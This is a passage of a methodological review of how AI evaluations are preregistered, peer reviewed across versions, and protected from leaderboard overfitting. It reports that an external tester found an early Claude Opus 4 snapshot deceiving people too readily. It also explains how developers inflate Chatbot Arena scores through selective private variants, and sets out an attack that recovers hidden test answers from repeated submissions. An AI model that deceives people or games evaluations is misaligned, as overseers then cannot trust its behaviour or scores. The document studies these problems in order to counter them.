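Developers who test their own product can also reach a favourable result by changing the product until it passes. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, tried to prevent this in a study of their company's software for writing social media posts. Before the main experiment, they fixed the 96 tasks, the LLM judge, the scoring rules and the stopping rules. They also limited how many times they could modify the system, although they do not state the limit, and kept every failed attempt on record. They excluded the 44 tasks they had used during development.

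The experiment tested whether four kinds of added context improved the posts. The best result came from giving the model a brand profile, which raised brand consistency by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.031). The registered correction for four tests multiplied this p-value by four, to 0.122, so none of the four results was significant. Without a registered list of tests, the company could have reported only the brand profile result and called it a success.

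The choice of judge also mattered. On a subset of 24 tasks reviewed by people, the brand profile had a slightly negative effect. Adding examples of successful past posts had a slightly negative effect according to the LLM judge and a positive one according to the human reviewers. The human reviews are not a reliable standard, because the two original reviewers agreed no more than chance would predict. But a company free to pick its judge after seeing the results could have promoted either feature.

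The LLM calls for the whole experiment cost about 28.5 yuan, or roughly $4, so money would not have stopped Zhao and colleagues from rerunning it. But they accept that they can't reuse the 96 tasks as independent evidence for an improved version. Likewise, if developers change a product in response to test results, the next confirmatory version of a living evaluation needs new tasks. The study still has a weakness that registration could not fix, because the host did not provide a fixed revision of the model that wrote the posts.

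### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. The process has two stages:

1. The authors submit the research question, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can still improve the design, and the journal may then promise to publish the study whatever it finds.
2. The authors run the study and submit the results. Reviewers check whether they followed the plan and whether the conclusions fit the data, but the journal can't reject the paper because the results are disappointing.

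An ordinary preregistration does not protect authors from a journal that prefers positive results. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports. Registered reports may also test riskier hypotheses, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

The wait for the first review is a drawback when the tested model is already fixed. If the review took 137 days, journals' median time from submission to publication in Gabashvili's data, the model would be more than four months older before the experiment began. At the release rate in the study by Thomas and colleagues, about nine more eligible models would appear in that time.

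A selection rule removes most of this problem. The plan could commit to testing the first eligible model released after the journal accepts it, so a slow review would delay the study without making the model any older at the start. But the prompts might work less well on an unfamiliar model, so the plan would need a check for invalid answers and a rule for moving on to the next model. The second review would still add to the model's age at publication.

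Reviewers can also work faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited volunteers who aimed to review registered reports on the disease within 24 to 48 hours. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a free reviewing service that works with many journals, lets authors send a short summary first, then books reviewers for an agreed date while the authors finish the plan. It also accepts a single plan for several papers. This would suit a master protocol, because each group of new models could have its own results paper without another review of the design.

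Machine learning researchers have tried the format mainly at workshops. At a NeurIPS workshop on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, researchers submitted proposals for review before running their experiments and published the results later. Vaccaro recommends that conferences create permanent tracks for preregistered studies. Conference deadlines make this difficult because these studies need one round of review before the experiment and another after it.

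## Peer review and journals when a paper has many versions

Journals usually review one manuscript and publish it as one final article. A living evaluation goes through many versions, so readers need to know which one the reviewers checked and whether their approval still applies after the authors add a new model. Several venues already publish or review papers in stages, and their records give some idea of how much time this saves and whether it reduces scrutiny.

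### How existing venues review papers

F1000Research, an open-access platform for all scholarly fields, publishes articles first and reviews them afterwards. F1000Research's *How It Works* describes the steps:

1. Staff check the article's scope, ethics, data and English. No editor decides whether to accept it.
2. The platform publishes the article within a week of receiving the finished manuscript, with the label "Awaiting Peer Review".
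3. Staff invite reviewers, whose names and reports appear beside the article. Each reviewer chooses "Approved", "Approved with Reservations" or "Not Approved".
4. If the authors publish a revised version, the platform invites the same reviewers to report on it.
5. Databases such as PubMed and Scopus add the article once it has two approvals, or one approval and two approvals with reservations.

The biology journal eLife reviews only papers that are already public as preprints. Its editors choose which ones to review, and they chose about 35% in 2025. The journal then publishes every reviewed paper as a "Reviewed Preprint", even if the reviews are bad, along with the reviews and a short assessment that rates the evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". According to eLife's *Scientific Publishing*, authors can then revise the paper, get a new assessment, and decide when to declare a version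 final.

eLife's median time from submission to Reviewed Preprint was 96 days in 2025, according to Rodgers and Pattinson, who both work there. They compare this with an average of 250 days between a biomedical preprint and its journal article. The comparison favors eLife because the 250 days can include rejections by other journals and time spent revising, while the 96 days end before any revision. The 137-day median for journal articles on LLMs is a closer comparison, though those articles had usually been revised too.

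At eLife's median speed, the Oxford study of AI health advice would have appeared with its reviews on 8 August 2025, about six months earlier than it did but still one day after GPT-5's release.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts submissions all year, with no conference deadlines. Reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, and their reports are public. TMLR puts technical correctness above significance, so reviewers mainly ask whether the evidence supports the claims. This suits reruns, because showing that an old result still holds can be useful without being novel. Under the journal's guide for editors, reviewers should recommend a decision within a two-to-four-week window during the discussion with the authors, according to *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take*, an audit of 4,865 submissions.

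ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language technology, separates reviews from decisions. Authors submit a paper to a two-month cycle and receive several reviews and a meta-review that summarizes them. They can then revise the paper and resubmit it in a later cycle, or send the reviewed paper to a conference, which decides whether to accept it. The *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* promises continuity between rounds so that authors need not start again with every resubmission. Some authors dislike waiting for a separate decision after the reviews, and in 2024 ACL, the association behind the system, asked a committee to consider the complaint.

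Iacono proposes a layered scheme that would need no new type of journal. Authors would post current results, code and data as a dated preprint and add bridge tests in later versions. Meanwhile, a journal would review the design, the ethics and the claims that should outlast the tested model. In the Oxford study, for example, the models' scores would go in the preprint and the finding about how people use chatbots in the journal.

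| Venue or scheme | When reviewers report | What readers see | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1000Research | After publication | Every version, signed reports and the current status | One week to publication (stated) |
| eLife | After the preprint, before the journal's first version | Every version, the reviews and a rating | 96 days to the first reviewed version (measured median) |
| TMLR | Before acceptance | The paper and its reviews | Two to four weeks for reviewers' recommendations (target) |
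| ACL Rolling Review | Before a conference decides | The accepted paper | Two months per cycle (schedule) |
| Layered scheme | After the preprint, before the journal article | A dated preprint, then an article | Depends on the journal |

A preprint's results can already be out of date when it is posted. In the 40 records that Iacono audited, the newest model tested had a median age of 56 days in preprints and 395 days in journal articles. But three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 reported tests on models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

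Authors can also add newer models during an ordinary journal review, but few seem to. Of the 556 journal articles with a known submission date in *When Technology Outruns Science*, only 11 (2%) included a model released after that date, and some of those dates may be wrong. Authors who add no newer model can still attach the dated note that Iacono proposes. The note in Iacono's own paper lists two Google models announced in the ten days after the data cutoff, explains why they do not affect the findings and sets a date for the next review.

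### What happens to approval when a paper changes

F1000Research has the most detailed rules for later versions. F1000's *Article versioning* distinguishes a "Revised" version, usually written in response to reviewers, from an "Update", which adds small developments, typically after review has finished. Authors must summarise the changes in up to 300 words, and anyone who opens an old version sees a notice that a newer one exists.

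However, once an article has passed review, the databases index all of its versions, past and future, according to Lawrence and Tracz, writing for F1000. Later rejections might not change this. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seeking Acceptance at F1000 Research* (2013) reports that in 2012 the archive PubMed Central asked what would happen if an article received two approvals and then two rejections, and the answer was that it would stay indexed.

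The length of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs another review. A bridge test may add only one row to a table and still reverse the paper's conclusion, yet F1000's phrase "small developments" could cover that row. The rule Elliott and colleagues proposed for living systematic reviews fits better because it depends on how much the results or conclusions change.

F1000Research gives each version of a paper its own permanent identifier and puts the version number and review status in the citation, straight after the title, as in "[version 2; 2 approved, 1 not approved]". On arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, authors can cite a particular version by adding its number to the identifier. A link without the number always opens the newest version, as arXiv's *Submission Version Availability* explains, so a reader who follows it may not find the figure that the citing paper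 quoted.

ArXiv asks authors to give a reason for each replacement. Its guide *To replace an article* warns that readers "will generally assume the worst" if no reason is given. Same-day edits do not create a new version number.

**Credit for updates.** The people who rerun a test may not be those who designed it. F1000 lets the author list change between versions if everyone on the old and new lists agrees, and it records what each new author did. ArXiv allows a different author list for each version. Zenodo's guide *Manage versions* explains that the repository, which holds data and code, creates a separate linked record for every version, so each version can name its own contributors. None of these arrangements settles how much credit an update deserves, and a researcher who spends a month rerunning someone else's test may be listed only near the end of an existing paper's authors.

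**Correcting or retiring a paper.** F1000 lets only the original author submit a new version. If the original team loses interest, another team can publish a rerun, but not as a new version of the first paper. TMLR's editors can retract a paper with erroneous findings, even when the error was honest, according to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. But a correct finding about a model that no longer exists is not an error, so retraction would be inappropriate. On arXiv, authors can withdraw a paper, which adds a new version containing only the reason, but earlier versions stay public. The dated status notice used for living systematic reviews is the closest fit for an outdated evaluation, because it can mark a paper as no longer maintained without suggesting that it was wrong.

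### What review adds and what it misses

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people acted on papers before peer review. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley and colleagues (2022) compared biomedical preprints with their journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes did not alter the main message. The study could include only preprints that a journal had published by the end of April 2020, so it provides little evidence about weaker preprints that took longer or never reached a journal.

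eLife's ratings give a less reassuring picture, because they also show what reviewers thought of the first version. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, compared the first and final versions of 2,051 articles. Reviewers rated the evidence in the first version as "incomplete" or "inadequate" for 516 of them, or 25%. By the final version, the rating had risen for about three-quarters of these articles. Across all 2,051, it rose for 43.8%, stayed the same for 53.7% and fell for 2.4%.

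A reader who trusted every first version would have relied on weak evidence a quarter of the time. The reviewers who asked for the changes usually also judged the result, which may make the improvement look larger. Adamson also left out 516 papers whose authors had not declared a final version by the end of 2025, and some may have had problems their authors could not fix. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if review helps weak papers most. 87.2% of the articles that began as "compelling", the second-highest rating, kept that rating.

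Reviewers also miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58. Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. In 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

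A bad preprint can get past reviewers indirectly, through a meta-analysis that includes it. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, cut COVID-19 deaths by about 90%. At least two meta-analyses that included it passed peer review at journals. Jack Lawrence, a student in London, then found copied text in the preprint and impossible entries in its data, including patients who had died before the trial began. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021. One of the meta-analyses had reported a 56% reduction in deaths, but its authors no longer found a clear benefit after they left out suspect and weak trials.

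The reviewers of the meta-analyses saw only summaries of the trials, so they had little chance of noticing the impossible entries. Lawrence and colleagues therefore argued in *Nature Medicine* that meta-analysts should ask for the data on each patient. A "not peer reviewed" label would not have been enough, because the meta-analysts knew the paper was a preprint and used it anyway.

Journals had a similar failure. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths in COVID-19 patients, using hospital records from the company Surgisphere. The journal retracted it 13 days later because Surgisphere would not let independent auditors see the records. As with ivermectin, people outside the journal exposed the problem by asking about the data.

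For AI evaluations, the equivalent of patient data is the full set of prompts, answers and scores. When no human participants are involved, authors can usually publish these immediately, so anyone can check them before, during or after review. Review is better at finding missing comparisons and overstated claims. In the NYU Langone study, for example, review led to blinded ratings by physicians, which inspecting the original data could not have replaced.

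Review after publication may also be less thorough, though the evidence is old. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How Rigorous Is the Post-Publication Review Process at F1000 Research* (2013) compared early reviews on F1000 Research with those of four leading medical journals and concluded that the platform's reviewers made "very little effort to improve the paper". The platform was new then and has changed its process since.

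### Too few reviewers

If every update needed a full review, living evaluations would add to a workload that AI venues already struggle to handle. Submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 490 in 2017 to 11,672 in 2025, according to *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025). ICLR raised the number of area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, from 31 to 823, so each handled about 14 papers in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2017. Decisions in 2025 followed the average review score more closely than the trend from earlier years predicted. Yang and colleagues suggest that area chairs relied more on the averages because they had so many papers to decide on.

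Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder* that the conference ICML received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026. At the usual three to five reviews per paper, that requires about 80,000 to 133,000 reviews. Some researchers have suggested abandoning peer review and letting readers decide which work matters. Su and colleagues reject this because an average reader can't reliably judge every new paper, but they accept that reviewers can't keep up with the growth in submissions.

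ACL Rolling Review has started to limit demand. For its May 2026 cycle, it required authors to review more papers in return for having their own reviewed, and let those who objected withdraw without penalty. The organisers wrote in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* that some cycles had too many papers even counting only those submitted in good faith. Since October 2026, it has capped submissions at what its reviewers can handle. It guarantees a review only if the authors bring a qualified person to help with reviewing. Each person can do this for at most two submissions. An author can have at most 20 submissions, including at most five as first author.

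If TMLR fully reviewed one update to every paper it published in 2024, it would have about 50% more submissions to handle. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counts 908 papers published that year and about 150 submissions a month, or 1,800 a year. Authors might want to submit several updates per paper, since new models come out every few months.

AI can help write reviews, but it also adds to the number of papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that AI has made papers much easier to produce, while checking their evidence still takes a lot of work. Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers, including in a large trial at AAAI-26. But authors can test drafts on an AI reviewer until the score improves, without improving the evidence. Living evaluations could make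 this easier, since their authors would submit nearly the same paper many times.

### Citation indexes

Researchers also have to consider how employers and funders will count their papers. Many employers and funders use the impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Clarivate, the company that calculates it, stopped adding new eLife papers to its Web of Science index in October 2024. The next month, it said eLife would lose its impact factor, according to Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024).

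Clarivate objected that eLife publishes papers whether or not they pass review. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Disruption as an End in Itself* (2024) explains that such a journal can still have some papers indexed if it supplies a separate list of those that reviewers have validated, but it can't have an impact factor. eLife agreed to supply final versions with evidence rated "solid" or better, which it said made up 93% of the total. The index Scopus moved the journal to its preprint collection.

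Nandita Quaderi, who runs Web of Science, says that an exception for eLife would let "untrustworthy actors" profit from poor papers. Ashley Farley of the Gates Foundation, which funds research, says the policy reinforces outdated measures, according to The Publication Plan's *Over 100 institutions back eLife's reviewed preprint model* (2025). Quaderi's worry is reasonable, since a dishonest journal could publish anything and call the reviews a service to readers. But Clarivate treats eLife like such a journal even though eLife shows its ratings openly, while an ordinary journal that accepts a weak paper usually gives readers no rating.

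Submissions to eLife fell by 55% after the decision, from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025. They fell by 80% in China, 40% in the United States and 18% in the UK. Income from publication fees fell by 22%, according to eLife's *Annual Report*. More than 100 funders and institutions told eLife that they still consider its papers when they assess researchers, so official policies alone do not explain the drop. Rodgers and Pattinson found that universities often say they have stopped relying on journal metrics while individual departments continue to use them.

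Rodgers and Pattinson also argue that eLife mainly lost weak submissions. They point out that its editors sent 35% of papers for review in 2025, up from 27%. The editors may instead have become less selective when they had fewer papers to choose from. eLife's reviewers gave similar ratings before and after the change, which counts against that explanation, but reviewers may unconsciously adjust their standards to the papers they receive.

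F1000Research avoids this conflict by sending an article to the indexes only after reviewers approve it. An AI journal that published living evaluations could do the same for first versions, but it would still have to decide whether a paper stays approved after an update. F1000Research keeps the approval in place, which a strict index might not accept.

### ArXiv's rule on computer science reviews

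Preprint servers have also begun to require more checks. In October 2025, arXiv announced that it would accept review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators had previously accepted some at their discretion. ArXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media. ArXiv said LLMs had made such papers easy to produce.

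The rule does not cover papers that report new experiments, so researchers can still post a benchmark or a bridge test immediately. But a living review of AI research must now wait for peer review before its first version can be posted in arXiv's computer science section, which removes much of the advantage of a preprint. Authors can use another repository, and Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to post there, but fewer AI researchers are likely to look outside arXiv.

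Updates are also hard to notice on arXiv. arXiv posts each update of a living review as a new version of the original paper, even if the original is several years old. This keeps the history in one place, but a review with entirely new conclusions may have an old identifier that makes it look outdated.

ArXiv can suspend authors for a year if they submit a paper with clear signs of unchecked LLM output, such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A team that uses an LLM to rewrite its paper after every model release therefore needs someone to check each version.

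### Rolling publication outside journals

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in the UK, began as an annual review of research on advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Its writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added two shorter Key Updates that year because the field was moving too fast for one annual report. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The second full report followed in February 2026.

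The report has no journal editor. Its writers decide on the content, with technical feedback from an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and by international bodies such as the EU and the UN. Each Key Update is a separate document on part of the subject, so the writers can publish it without reviewing the whole report again. But readers have to work out which passages of the last full report it replaces.

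AI developers publish results even faster in system cards, which describe how a company tested a model and what risks it found. A card usually appears with the model, so the results are current, but the company chooses the tests and writes the text. Companies also update cards as a product changes. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-5 card in August 2025 and later added separate documents on a coding version and on how the model handles emotional distress.

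Outside organisations test some models before release, and the company may include their findings in the system card. This is the closest system cards come to peer review, but the testers may not see the final model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the evaluation company Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and released a later snapshot, saying it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's verdict therefore applied to a version the public never used, and readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests of the released version.

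## Selective submission and overfitting on public leaderboards

A public leaderboard is updated whenever someone submits a new model, but its scores can still be too high. Developers can test many versions privately and publish only the best score, or use the feedback from each attempt to tune the next.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, the best-known open leaderboard, began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that do not affect the ranking.

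The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which closely resembles the Rasch model used to link benchmark versions. On the leaderboard's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site, reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. With a 24-point difference, voters who don't declare a tie would prefer Gemini's answer to Claude's about 53% of the time. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

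The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. A new model can therefore join at any time and needs only enough votes for a stable score (1,000 or more, according to the operators). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists 13 additions to the text ranking in September 2026. Visitors also supply new questions every day, so the operators don't have to write any.

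### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated how many unreleased models each developer was testing under code names on Chatbot Arena. It used 5,800 comparisons collected from January to March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had made them. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and they cover only three months.

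The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered publicly also differed from the one it released. Meta had tuned the entered version for conversation, and it reached second place in April 2025. The released version came 32nd when the operators added it.

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers had far more data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all questions and votes, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, whereas the highest share for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

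To see how useful the data might be, they fine-tuned a small Cohere model on three mixtures of training data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
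| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering the kind of questions the site's visitors ask, but no better at general knowledge questions. Also, 7.3% of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with a large sample of one month's questions has already seen some of those asked the following month.

Finally, the operators had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although their public list of retired models named only 47. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, but the mix of questions changes. The share in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian or Chinese might now deserve a higher rank. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring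 one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

### How much the best of several scores overstates a model

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score equals the true value plus random noise from the votes. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the chance that no score is more than x standard deviations above the true value is Φ(x)^10, where Φ(x) is the chance for one score. Setting this to one half gives a median highest score 1.50 standard deviations above the true value. The average is slightly higher, at about 1.54.

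Converting this into leaderboard points requires the size of the noise. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the formula above gives a standard deviation of roughly 347 / √votes. IT之家 reported that in early September 2026 the leading model had 27,189 votes and a 95% interval of ±5 points. The formula gives ±4, which is close to the published figure.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 27,000 votes each |
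|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 5 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by secretly submitting the same model twice. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The leaderboard's operators correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap. Two identical models with that much uncertainty would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point difference is not unusual. But the noise was still large enough for a developer to gain four places by keeping only the higher score.

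Testing the chosen variant again with new voters removes this bias. The developer picked the variant partly because its first score was lucky, but the noise in the new votes is independent of that luck and averages zero, so the new score equals the true value on average. If the developer can discard the variant after a bad second score and start again, the second score is also subject to selection.

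The old votes must also be left out. If ten variants had 1,000 votes each, the winner's excess would be about 17 points. Adding 2,000 new votes would reduce it to about 6 points (17 × 1,000 / 3,000), whereas using only the new votes would eliminate it.

Variants usually differ in quality as well. Suppose their true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points, and the best of ten scores about 22 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, which a new test would remove. The other 11 points are a real advantage with the site's voters.

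### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena, as the operators were then called, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table above. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and a summary in their paper gives about 100 points from 10. Noise alone could produce a 50-point gain only if each variant had fewer than about 200 votes. The simulation therefore probably includes real differences between variants, whose size the researchers had to assume.

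LMArena considers those differences legitimate, arguing that a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model. Whether that is fair depends on what the chosen variant is better at. Users benefit if it gives more accurate answers. But if it is only better at pleasing the site's voters, its higher score is weak evidence of its usefulness elsewhere, and a new test on the same site would not reveal the problem.

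Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. LMArena said open models received 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% in an early version of the paper. The later version separates open-weight from fully open-source models, which together received 38.6%. LMArena also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the training experiment does not prove that a model would gain as much on the live site.

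The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. LMArena pointed out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, allowed only models available to outsiders on the public leaderboard. This keeps models that readers can't use out of the rankings, but it also hides every rejected variant, and the number of variants each company had tested was not public.

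Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and the operators have fully adopted only one, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | The operators' policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the capacity of the system |
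| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

LMArena now also marks a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before releasing it, until enough people have voted on it after the release. It had first promised this only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers all developers but doesn't specify how many votes are needed or whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. Developers who want a score on release day must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, a rule that might have prevented the confusion over Llama 4.

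Since November 2025, Arena has shown the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, and since July 2025 it has kept a log of changes to its methods. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. The operators found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, so they adjusted the scores for both biases. In July, they recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. They gave no reason in the log, but the change shows that they can choose to discard older votes.

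LMArena shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June, it reported more than 82 million votes. Its income comes from a paid service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed results, and that income had reached $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena now earns money from companies that it ranks, some of which might object to a rule that published their failed variants. Singh and colleagues found that the operators remove private comparisons from the data they release, so outsiders can't easily check how many variants a company tests.

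### Learning the answers to a hidden test

Developers can overfit to a leaderboard's fixed set of hidden questions without seeing any of them, just by submitting many sets of answers and looking at the scores.

Suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no questions. Someone who knows nothing submits 101 sets of random answers, which score about 50% each. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so all 101 now beat chance, by an average of 1.3 points. They then submit the answer that most of the sets give to each question. This combined submission will score about 60%, although its author would still get only 50% on new questions.

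Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in *The Ladder* (2015) and proposed an algorithm to limit it. The organisers reveal a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin:

1. Before the contest, they choose a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. They score each submission on the hidden questions but don't show the result yet.
3. If the score beats the displayed best by more than the margin, they round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and display it.
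4. Otherwise, they display the old best score again, so the team can't tell whether its new submission was slightly better or much worse.

| Submission | Hidden score | Score needed | Displayed best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | None | 71% |
| 2 | 71.9% | Over 72% | 71% |
| 3 | 72.6% | Over 72% | 73% |
| 4 | 73.8% | Over 74% | 73% |
| 5 | 74.3% | Over 74% | 74% |

With a one-point margin, the displayed score can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions a team makes, so the team learns very little about the hidden answers. In the attack above, a two-point margin would usually leave the displayed score at 52% or 54%. The attacker would not know which of the other sets had scored above 50% and so could not combine them.

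Blum and Hardt proved that for n questions and k submissions, a suitable margin keeps the error of the displayed best score to the order of:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

If the organisers show every exact score, an attacker who makes k submissions to a test of n questions can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, that is about 32 percentage points, ignoring constants. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which posts a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, limits the error to about 12 points on the same basis, and ten times as many submissions would barely change that limit. But 12 points is still too much for most leaderboards, so the guarantee is mainly useful for very large tests. The Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin. Blum and Hardt therefore offered a version that sets the margin from the uncertainty in the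 difference between two submissions, and on past entries to a Kaggle contest it gave a ranking close to the real one.

### How much overfitting researchers have found

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, and many expected the scores to be badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original.

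The pattern did not look like overfitting, however. The models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test, later models should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had selected the new images, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained.

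*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle contests. During a contest, teams see their scores on one part of the test data. The organisers calculate the final ranking on another part, which they use only once. The two sets of scores were similar in most contests, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One likely reason is that different models make many of the same mistakes. When every variant answers the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all their scores, and picking the best one benefits only from the luck they don't share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the expected excess for the best of ten falls from 1.54 standard deviations to about 0.49 (1.54 × √(1 − 0.9)). On Chatbot Arena, each variant meets different voters with different questions, so they share much less of the luck. This makes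 the site easier to beat by trying repeatedly than a fixed test, although it is harder to memorise.

With language models, contamination became a further problem. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that assigned higher probability to the original questions tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorised them.

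The reassuring results from 2019 therefore apply to people who repeatedly saw their scores on hidden or unused test data. They provide little evidence about models that have trained on the questions, or about a developer who privately tests 27 variants on a leaderboard with noisy votes.

### Comparing the safeguards

Organisers can reduce these problems in several ways, and most of the safeguards address only some of them.

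| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions | Some lucky picks and most attacks that need many attempts | Teams with several accounts, and training on leaked questions | Developers get less feedback |
| Publishing every result | Hiding bad scores | Tuning a model to the leaderboard | Companies reveal unreleased models and may stay away |
| Sealed rerun of the chosen version | Inflation from luck and from fitting the first test | Real skill at pleasing a particular set of voters | New questions or votes, and a delay |
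| Log of withdrawn entries | Hiding the number of attempts | The rejected scores, unless the log includes them | Some loss of secrecy for developers |
| The Ladder | Learning from small changes in the score | Training on leaked questions | Small improvements stay invisible |

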